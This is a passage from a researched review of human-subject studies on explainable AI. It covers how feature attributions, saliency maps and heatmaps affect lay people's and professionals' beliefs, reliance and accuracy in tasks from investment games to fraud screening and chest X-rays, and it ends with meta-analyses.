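Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, changed the setting much more. They first had 607 lay people play an abstract investment game, and then had 153 real-estate professionals estimate apartment prices. In both studies, they tested whether feature attributions change how much weight people give each piece of information, and whether the change lasts after the AI is gone.

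In the game, an investor starts with 10 units and sees ten traits of a borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the person has older siblings. If the investor keeps the money, both players end up with 10. If the investor hands it over, the borrower can either repay, leaving both with 20, or keep everything, leaving the investor with nothing and the borrower with 30. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay.

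Participants always played the investor. They made 10 decisions alone, then 20 about other borrowers with an AI's predictions, then 10 alone about the same borrowers as at the start. Half of the participants also saw colored bars showing how much each trait had counted for or against repayment in the AI's prediction. Nobody learned the outcome of any decision until the end.

The researchers couldn't directly observe how much weight participants gave to a trait, so they estimated it from the decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants are initially 5 percentage points less likely to invest in a very competitive borrower. After working with the AI, the gap is 6 points for those who saw only predictions and 12 for those who also saw explanations. The weight has risen by 1 point in the first group and 7 in the second, so the explanations account for 6 of those 7 points. This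 comparison, called *difference in differences*, removes changes that would have happened without explanations, such as those due to practice.

The explanations presented competitiveness as strong evidence against repayment and patience as strong evidence for it. Participants who saw these explanations gave both traits more weight, both with the AI and after it was removed. Predictions alone had no reliable lasting effect on the weight participants gave any trait.

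Participants responded differently to the explanations about agreeableness. They initially gave this trait more weight than any other, but the explanations indicated that it hardly mattered. They reduced its weight by about 45% while the explanations were on the screen, then returned to roughly their original view. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits what one already believes.

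This result depends on participants having beliefs about the traits. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz say in *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, the article's online appendix, that they tried to choose traits about which people wouldn't hold strong beliefs. The participants' beliefs therefore made the game less abstract than the researchers intended.

The explanations also made decisions worse. The table shows how often participants made the choice that earned them more.

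| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After the AI | 62.7% | 56.5% |

Much of the loss came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, participants with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without. Yet the most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time, almost as often as the others (79.8%).

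These figures also show how much the harm depended on this particular game. Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so someone who invested every time would have been right more often than the AI, which was right about 69% of the time. Any explanation that gave people a new reason to refuse was therefore likely to hurt them. In a game where most competitive borrowers kept the money, the same change in weight would have helped.

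### What the professionals did

The professionals had worked in real estate for 13.8 years on average. They estimated the asking price per square meter of real German apartments, which differed only in the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. This time Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. Before and after the part with the AI, each participant used sliders to state how many euros each feature added to or subtracted from the price.

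In between, one group estimated prices without help, another saw an AI's predictions, and a third also saw SHAP values in euros. On average, stated beliefs changed by 166 euros without help, 165 euros with predictions alone and 299 euros with explanations. To find out what pulled the beliefs, the researchers treated each later belief as a mixture:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

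If someone first thinks a balcony adds 200 euros, sees an explanation with a value of 600 euros and ends up at 300, their earlier belief has a weight of 0.75 and the explanation has a weight of 0.25. In the regression based on this weighting, explanations raised the weight of the SHAP values by about 25 percentage points and lowered the weight of earlier beliefs by about as much.

The professionals also moved further toward explanations that fit what they already thought. The estimated weight was 0.30 when the explanation and the earlier belief had opposite signs, and 0.47 when they had the same sign. For beliefs held with high confidence, the weights were 0.15 and 0.45. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference wasn't reliable.

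Finally, everyone estimated the price of an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. When the district had few Green voters, professionals who had seen explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne gave lower estimates than the other groups (3,140 euros, against 4,752 without help and 5,141 with predictions alone). When the district had many Green voters, they gave higher estimates, although the evidence for this was weaker. They had apparently applied a pattern from those cities to Chemnitz. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in how accurate the groups' estimates were.

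Both studies found that explanations, but not predictions alone, change people's beliefs about which information matters, and that the change is larger when the explanation fits their earlier beliefs. This agreement is impressive because the studies differed in task, participants, attribution method (LIME in the game), format and way of measuring beliefs. But if the results had disagreed, nobody could have said which of these differences was responsible.

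The results on confirmation bias also agree less closely than they seem to. In the game, the conflicting explanation gave a trait less weight than people did. For the apartments, a conflicting explanation had the opposite sign from the person's belief. Lay people returned to their old view of agreeableness, whereas professionals moved toward conflicting explanations, but less far.

Giving more weight to explanations that fit earlier beliefs is not necessarily a bias. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it fit those beliefs. That is true if the person knows how reliable the explanation is. But a professional who is unsure of its reliability may reasonably take an implausible value as a sign that the AI is wrong, especially when confident in the earlier belief.

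### The same explanations in three image tasks

Differences in results between an artificial task and a realistic one may not be due to realism, because results can also differ between two equally artificial tasks. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six attribution methods in three image tasks, with 1,150 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. About 240 people per task passed the attention checks and other screening.

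In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the AI's answer and a map of the areas that had influenced it, then predicted the AI's answers for seven new images without maps. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the image, which were unrelated to the AI. This group was included to check whether having any map would make people try harder.

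In one task, the AI distinguished huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In another, it distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which lay people can't easily do. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. The table gives accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three rounds, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. A dagger marks methods that were reliably better than no maps.

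| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the AI | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Only SmoothGrad reliably helped in two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. Saliency tied for the lowest score of the six methods for huskies and wolves but was among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the AI uses. Grad-CAM and Occlusion mark broad areas, which suits a snowy background, while Saliency picks out fine details such as the veins of a leaf. Their explanation is plausible, but the leaf scores all lie between 1.05 and 1.13, with about 30 people per method, so their order could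 easily change in a new sample.

Colin and colleagues explain the failure with the foxes by distinguishing *where* the AI looks from *what* it sees there. Highlighting the background is enough to show that the AI relies on snow, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether their length, shape or color matters. The researchers used software to estimate how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes would look to a person. Maps were less useful when these areas were more similar, and for the foxes they were very similar.

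This account concerns the content of explanations, so it could apply well beyond these images. But the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in the AI model and in participants' prior knowledge. A direct test would keep the fox images and add the missing information, for example by stating that the AI relies on ear length.

The researchers also examined faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what drives the AI's answer. More faithful methods weren't more useful, and may have been less useful. But the methods also differed in how cluttered and detailed their maps were, so this doesn't mean that faithfulness is irrelevant.

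In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an abstract task to separate correctness from these other properties. Two hundred people learned to predict how a simulated AI classified artificial curves. Highlighting marked the part of each curve the AI had supposedly used, and overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

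Correctness can therefore matter even though it didn't predict which of the six real methods was most useful. The abstract task was better for finding this effect, but the comparison of real methods shows that other differences between them can outweigh it. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI well, and some who predicted it well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

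### Which results carried over

The studies suggest that some kinds of result carry over better than others.

| Kind of result | Example | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Explanations change which information people consider important | Yes, from the game to apartment prices |
| Direction of the effect on decisions | Explanations make decisions worse | Not found for apartment prices |
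| Ranking by preference | People prefer similar plates to ingredient lists | No, it reversed when people made the decision themselves |
| Ranking by usefulness | Grad-CAM helps people predict the AI most | Not clearly, from huskies and wolves to leaves |
| Effect size | Grad-CAM improves predictions by 34% | No, the gain was 10% for leaves, and there was none for foxes |

It makes sense that the process carried over while its effect on decisions did not. When an explanation leads people to give a piece of information more weight, the effect on their decisions depends on how informative that piece is and how much weight they gave it before. Both can differ between tasks, even if people respond to the explanation in the same way. To predict the effect at the bank, a researcher would need to know both the process and how income and savings relate to repayment there.

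Effect sizes also depend on how much room for improvement a task leaves. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed experiments on recognizing fake hotel reviews and judging the sentiment of texts, and found that the room for improvement differed substantially.

It is harder to judge whether rankings of explanations will carry over to real tasks. A ranking should be stable if one explanation conveys everything another does and is easier to read, as with the highlighted path through the maze and the written directions. The ranking is likely to change if the explanations convey different things, because different tasks require different information. It can also appear to change just because the methods are nearly equal. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three kinds of saliency map. Which kind was best depended on whether they were judged by ratings, tests of understanding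 or computed measures.

All of this rests on very few studies. Only Bauer and colleagues compared an abstract task with one done by professionals, and they didn't observe the professionals at work. A process seems more likely to carry over when researchers describe it broadly. For example, it is easier to confirm in a second study that explanations change beliefs than to confirm a prediction of how much each belief will change.

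### Testing the same content at several levels of realism

A more informative study would compare the same two explanations several times and add realism in steps. The bank could compare attributions with counterfactuals as follows:

| Version | Cases | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Invented creatures | Lay people |
| Named | The same cases, relabeled as loan applications | Lay people |
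| Professional | The same relabeled cases | Loan officers |
| Realistic | Past applications in the bank's own software | Loan officers |

The first three versions would have the same numbers, the same AI mistakes and the same explanations apart from the labels. If counterfactuals worked better in the named version but not in the professional one, the officers' knowledge or experience would be the likely reason. If the advantage of counterfactuals disappeared only in the realistic version, the researchers would look for the cause in the applications and the software. In every version, some participants would predict the AI's answer and others would make the decision, so the researchers could separate the effect of the question from the effect of the setting.

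Existing studies each cover a single step. Chen and colleagues came close to comparing the abstract and named versions. They asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a simulated AI that highlighted either age or education. Participants who saw these two inputs labeled only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the AI more often, presumably because they had less basis for disagreeing. Those who saw the real names agreed more when the explanation fit their own ideas about income.

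But the researchers planned to compare different explanations only in the group with real names, so the experiment doesn't show whether names change the effect of an explanation. That group also answered questions about age, education and income beforehand, which may have made them rely more on their own views. The alcohol and chemical experiments from Trinity College Dublin did compare explanation types in both domains, but their groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

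*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares lay people with professionals. Ninety-five people, some of them experienced tutors, used versions of the language model GPT-4 to help them judge how well tutors had praised students. People who weren't tutors followed the AI more consistently and gained more from it, while experienced tutors often overruled correct suggestions. A study with lay people alone would therefore have overestimated how much the AI's advice helps tutors. Overall, written reasons increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, but highlighting parts of the text did not.

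Other researchers have repeated a comparison in two domains, but without an abstract version. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a test of how performance affects trust in two domains with different stakes, one of them medical. The effect didn't differ detectably between them. The article cautions that this doesn't show the effect is the same everywhere, and recommends repeating the medical part with real patients and staff. The study varied performance rather than explanation content. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) does concern explanations, but its factory and radiology tasks are both realistic.

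One reason nobody in these studies went through all the steps may be the number of participants required. Suppose 50 people per group are enough to detect the advantage of counterfactuals in the abstract version. Detecting that the advantage is only half as large among loan officers would require about 400 per group. The difference is half as big, which requires four times as many people, and comparing two differences doubles the statistical noise (the variance), which requires twice as many again.

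A complete reversal is much easier to detect. If the advantage counterfactuals had among lay people became an equally large disadvantage among officers, about 25 people per group would be enough by the same calculation. Small studies can therefore detect reversals, such as the one in preferences for similar plates and ingredient lists, but they can't show that an effect stays the same size. Researchers need fewer people if each officer judges some cases with each type of explanation. They can also decide in advance how large a difference would matter to the bank, and test whether the actual difference is smaller.

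## Studies with professionals doing their own work

Few workplaces could supply hundreds of professionals for one experiment. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where a total of 56 people were available on one shift. Studies like this can usually compare only a few versions of a system. But they use tasks and data from the participants' own field, whereas the real-estate professionals who estimated apartment prices had only three facts to work with.

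### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The factory workers had 35 minutes to sort photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Each worker saw a reference photograph of a faultless board and an AI's score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Workers in one of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had detected possible defects. The analysis excluded six workers who hadn't finished in time and two who had approved every board, leaving 48.

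In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists judged online whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. The radiologists too saw either a score alone or a score with a heatmap. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty cases and the share of faultless cases that a person judges correctly, so someone who approves everything scores 50%.

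| | Factory: score | Factory: score and heatmap | Radiology: score | Radiology: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, and both gains were statistically significant. The heatmaps didn't slow people down in either experiment.

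Most of the improvement came from following the AI more. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, so participants who saw only the score would have done better, on average, by always accepting its prediction. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five boards and five X-rays. Workers with only the score made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards, and those with heatmaps made about 3. Nearly all of this difference came from rejecting fewer correct predictions.

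The evidence that heatmaps help people catch an AI's mistakes therefore comes from five boards, and the results for the five X-rays suggest the opposite. If the AI had been wrong more often, the radiologists' greater willingness to follow it could have done more harm than good. Defects and lesions were also more common than in the participants' normal work, although this was equally true for both groups.

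### Reasons or a place to look

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts could compare the AI's explanation with what they know. A heatmap also lets a worker compare a single spot with the reference photograph, whereas a worker who sees only a score of 60 has to search the whole board for a missing component. This fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations help when they make checking easy enough.

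In the factory, the heatmap marked where a board differed from a faultless one. If it worked as intended, it showed the suspected defect, so the worker could see what was wrong without knowing how the AI had reached its score.

A repetition of the factory task with lay people from Mechanical Turk supports this interpretation. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 points for the factory workers. Because the lay people gained almost as much as the workers, most of the benefit can't have depended on professional knowledge. This is a rare case of similar effect sizes for professionals and lay people, though both groups judged the same photographs.

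*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* comes closer to testing the effect of location alone. Physicians received a diagnosis either with or without marks on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible. According to Senoner and colleagues, experts made these marks, so the marks didn't show how any AI had reached its answer. The marks still helped physicians who weren't specialists in the task. But the advice was always correct, so the experiment didn't test whether such marks help people reject bad advice.

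Chaszczewicz describes tests with scrambled models, which showed that heatmaps from a real model may not reveal its reasons. The heatmaps could still draw a radiologist's attention to a suspicious area. To separate the benefit of seeing the model's reasons from the benefit of knowing where to look, Senoner and colleagues could add a group that sees an expert's marks at the same suspected defects. If those marks helped as much as the heatmaps, the location would be enough to explain the gain.

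### The same fraud analysts, two conclusions

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied three professional analysts who check an online retailer's orders for fraud. The retailer's system automatically approves orders with a low risk score and rejects those with a high one, leaving the uncertain ones to the analysts. In the experiment, the analysts first judged orders without the score, then with it, and finally with the score and an explanation.

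The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, in green if they lowered the risk and red if they raised it. All three methods used the same layout, so only the content differed. LIME's explanations were the most repetitive, with one feature appearing in about 90% of them, and the analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide quickly.

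Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and retailer but changed the setup:

- Fraud made up 15% of the orders, as it does in the analysts' real work, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague instead of having to accept or reject it.
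- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.
- Each condition had 500 orders instead of 200 or 300.
- Two placebo conditions explained the score with random features or with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Analysts saw the order and | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
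| Score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

The revenue measure weights mistakes by how much they cost the retailer. If an analyst approves a fraudulent $100 order, the measure counts a loss of $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 order counts as a loss of $80. Half of the blocked customers will probably pay some other way, so the expected loss on the sale is $50. A 10% chance of losing $300 in future purchases adds the other $30.

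Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the analysts protected the retailer. Because only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, someone who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, although neither result differed reliably from those with the score alone.

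Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small changes to an experiment can reverse its findings. They write that the 2021 study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported in that study that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two studies therefore disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. The effect of the score reversed more clearly, lowering accuracy in 2021 and raising it in 2022.

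The more realistic fraud rate alone doesn't account for this reversal. If the analysts in 2021 had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate orders, but only 15% of the orders had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% without the score, 72% with it, and between 78% and 81% with explanations. Overall accuracy would have been close to that of 2022, but the score would still have made the analysts less accurate.

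The fraud rate may also have affected how the analysts behaved. In 2021 they missed most of the fraud, perhaps because they expected it to be about as rare as it is at work. Other possible causes are the option to pass orders on, the analysts' growing experience, and chance. The drop in accuracy in 2021 came from two samples of 200 orders (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe and colleagues changed many things at once to make the study realistic, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

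In both studies, the analysts always worked without the score first, so practice may have contributed to their greater speed with it. The time saved in the 2022 study also depended on the assumption that each order passed to a senior colleague adds 10 minutes. The analysts passed on 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The later slowdown with explanations is more convincing, because practice should have made the analysts faster.

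The placebo conditions provide the best evidence about content. The analysts rated the information in random and irrelevant explanations much lower, so they could tell these explanations from real ones. But real explanations didn't lead to better decisions than the placebos. With real explanations, the analysts were sure of more of their decisions (27% to 36%, compared with 24% with the score alone), but the share of orders they passed on didn't fall. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, in which case its explanations would have added little.

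In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported skipping explanations that didn't make sense, while another reported checking them carefully. The interviews also showed that the experiment was less stressful than the real job and lacked the regular feedback analysts get on their mistakes. At work, their managers also change the priorities, for example during the Black Friday sales, so no single formula for lost revenue fits the job all year.

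### Text and saliency maps for chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined how AI advice and explanations interact when either can be wrong. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, they judged whether a finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia, was present. They saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

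Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from whether it described the AI's reasoning correctly. An explanation might accurately describe a shadow on the lung but use it to support the wrong diagnosis.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Accuracy with text was 6.2 points lower than with maps and 7.3 points lower than with both |
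| Wrong advice, relatively correct explanation | With text, participants were about 10% more likely to accept the advice than with no explanation |
| Right advice, relatively incorrect explanation | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with maps and 5.7 points higher than with both |
| Correct explanation of right advice, or incorrect explanation of wrong advice | Accuracy with both was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text |

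Text explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. These effects cancelled out over all the X-rays, and accuracy didn't differ reliably between the four conditions, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the over-reliance.

The last row of the table describes explanations whose quality matched that of the advice. In those cases, the user can tell from a poor explanation that the advice is poor too. But a hospital can't show only matching explanations, because it would have to know in advance which advice was wrong. When the quality didn't match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with both, although the second result could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

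Participants preferred text and ranked maps last, below no explanation at all. They also judged the AI with maps to be less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. As in the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, choosing the explanation that participants preferred would have led to more over-reliance.

The study doesn't show that the text format caused the over-reliance, because the texts also contained more information. They could mention the size, severity and certainty of a finding, while the maps showed only where it was. When participants saw a map along with the same kind of text, they accepted wrong advice less often, perhaps because the map gave them a way to check the text. Kayser and colleagues could test the effect of format alone by adding a text that gives only the location.

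### What observation revealed in a children's clinic

An experiment can compare only the explanations that researchers have thought of. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a team in Norway for 18 months as it looked for an explanation that clinicians could use. The team's AI estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The condition has no known biomarker, and clinicians rely heavily on experience that they find hard to put into words.

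The developers asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the developers showed them the AI's estimates without any explanation and waited for questions. To limit the effect on the infants' care, the developers did this only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The first estimate agreed with the clinicians' judgment and prompted no questions. For the second infant, the AI estimated a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

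The researchers spent 73 hours observing the clinicians at work. Once, three clinicians disagreed about an infant. One replayed a 10-second clip several times, pointing at the screen, until the other two also saw the signs. They agreed without naming what they had seen.

This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second part of the video, so that clinicians could replay the parts rated as risky. With the third infant, the clinicians went to a high-risk part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually harmless on its own. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," one of them said.

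The developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP or saliency maps. If they had started with an experiment, they would probably have compared several of these and left out the graph. The graph does not show how the AI reached its estimate. Like the factory heatmap, it shows people where to look, and they judge for themselves what they find. Sporsem and colleagues call this an *evaluative requirement*, meaning that the system must let users compare its output with their own assessment.

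The eighth infant was the most serious test of the graph. The AI estimated a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician watched the video again and did an additional assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The case shows how the AI's output became part of the clinicians' work, but not whether it improved their decisions. Only nine infants took part, and no comparison group saw the estimates without the graph. Clinicians also often can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two years old. The high estimate alone might have led the clinician to check again. An experiment could compare the graph with the overall estimate alone, and with a graph that marks parts of the video at random.

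### Which part of the system made the difference

Few results come from live use. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found only two that showed explanations to clinical users and none that tested whether the explanations influenced their decisions. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received an AI's predictions with heatmaps during their normal work. The AI was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses, and as with the imagined null result at the bank, the result doesn't show why.

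Ud Din and colleagues also describe a more informative study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant. Practice could also have helped them in the last round, so a large benefit from the maps is less likely. In another study from the review, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

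A fixed order is a bigger problem when explanations appear to help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of skin lesions with an AI's diagnosis, and later judged the same images with the diagnosis, a text explanation and highlighted regions. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was equivalent to less than half an image out of 16, small enough that it could have come from seeing the images a second time. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) has the same problem. Its three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%.

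Chanda and colleagues also recorded where the dermatologists looked. The dermatologists' gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests they were working harder on those cases. Most studies with professionals record only the final decision and the time it took, so they can't show whether anyone used the explanation. Eye tracking can show whether people looked at the explanation, but not what they concluded from it.

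The Siemens experiment avoids these problems with order because workers were randomly assigned to get heatmaps or not. Its results are good evidence that adding these heatmaps to this AI's scores improved the inspection of these boards. That may be enough for a factory with the same boards and AI. But a factory that replaces the AI or wants to use simpler marks needs to know whether the workers benefited from the location, the shading or the extra confidence the heatmap gave them in the score.

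Testing each of these would take several more groups, and the factory had only one shift of workers. But lay people gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the workers did, so researchers could run the additional comparisons online with the same photographs, then test only the most promising version at the factory. They couldn't rely on this approach for fraud detection or cerebral palsy, where recognizing a bad recommendation takes years of experience.

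## What reviews and meta-analyses show across studies

Single experiments with professionals, such as the one at Siemens, are often small, and combining many studies reduces the influence of chance. Reviews combine studies by sorting and describing their findings, and meta-analyses by averaging them statistically. But studies of AI explanations differ in task, participants, AI and explanation all at once, so a combined result rarely shows why their results differ.

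### How many papers include a test with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* reports that 0.7% of explainable AI papers test explanations on people. Ashley Suh and three colleagues searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a test with people in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

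The calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as having no such test, but nobody read them to check. The search terms didn't include "user study" or "participants," two of the most common terms for describing one, and abstracts often don't mention such studies. For this reason, Müller (2024) relied partly on full-text searches in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of research on saliency maps.

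The true share is therefore probably much higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%, but they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included evaluations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their conference papers. Even so, most XAI papers lack a test with people, and some of the tests are poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't give the number of participants, and in many, participants were asked little more than whether the method was explainable.

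### What explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that researchers could score as right or wrong. The tasks included recognizing edible mushrooms, spotting fake hotel reviews and playing the investment game by Bauer and colleagues.

Haag measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants' scores vary. People who got an AI's advice with an explanation outperformed people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but outperformed people who got the advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, these effects would be about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice, but the two averages come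 from partly different studies, so the difference between them isn't the exact contribution of the advice.

The small advantage over advice alone may be overestimated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

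Only four studies had a high risk, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that weak methods inflated the results. In the comparison with no help, low-risk studies instead found the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. The average for advice alone may also be less certain than it looks, because it combines 68 comparisons, several of which often came from one study. Haag divided each control group among its comparisons to avoid counting the same people repeatedly, but comparisons from one study still share a task and an AI.

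An average near zero could mean that explanations hardly ever matter, or that they help in some studies and do harm in others. About half of the variation among the 68 results was beyond what chance would produce. Removing five unusual results reduced that share to 15% and left the average at 0.10, so most of this extra variation came from a few conditions. The explanations in those conditions may have suited their tasks unusually well or badly, so removing them doesn't show that the application context is unimportant.

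### When saliency maps help

Müller, who later ran the railway experiments, tried to find out when explanations help by reviewing only one kind, saliency maps. The review covers 68 studies of how these maps affect people's performance with images. In 47 of them, researchers compared giving people a map with giving them no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts total more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions. They also don't show how large the effects were, so a study with a large overall benefit and slight harm in one condition counts once for each.

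The results depended on several things:

| What differed | Maps tended to help | Maps tended not to help |
|---|---|---|
| Task about the AI | Detecting that it relies on the wrong part of the image | Understanding why it confuses two similar classes |
| Task about the image | Learning to tell similar categories apart | Classifying images, whether easy or hard |
| AI accuracy, task about the AI | The AI is wrong | The AI is right |
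| AI accuracy, task about the image | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
| Images | A single, distinctive object defines the class | The whole scene or the relation between objects defines it |
| Comparison | Random guessing | Other types of explanation |

Müller, like Colin and colleagues, explains much of this by noting that maps show only where the AI looked, so they should help only when knowing the location is enough. This would also explain the surprising result that distorting the maps usually made little difference, since a wrong location does little harm when people don't need the location.

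The account also fits the factory heatmaps, because workers needed to know where to look for a defect. Unlike the Siemens experiment, the available studies of this kind of search did not separate the benefit of the maps from the benefit of the AI's advice, so Müller couldn't include them.

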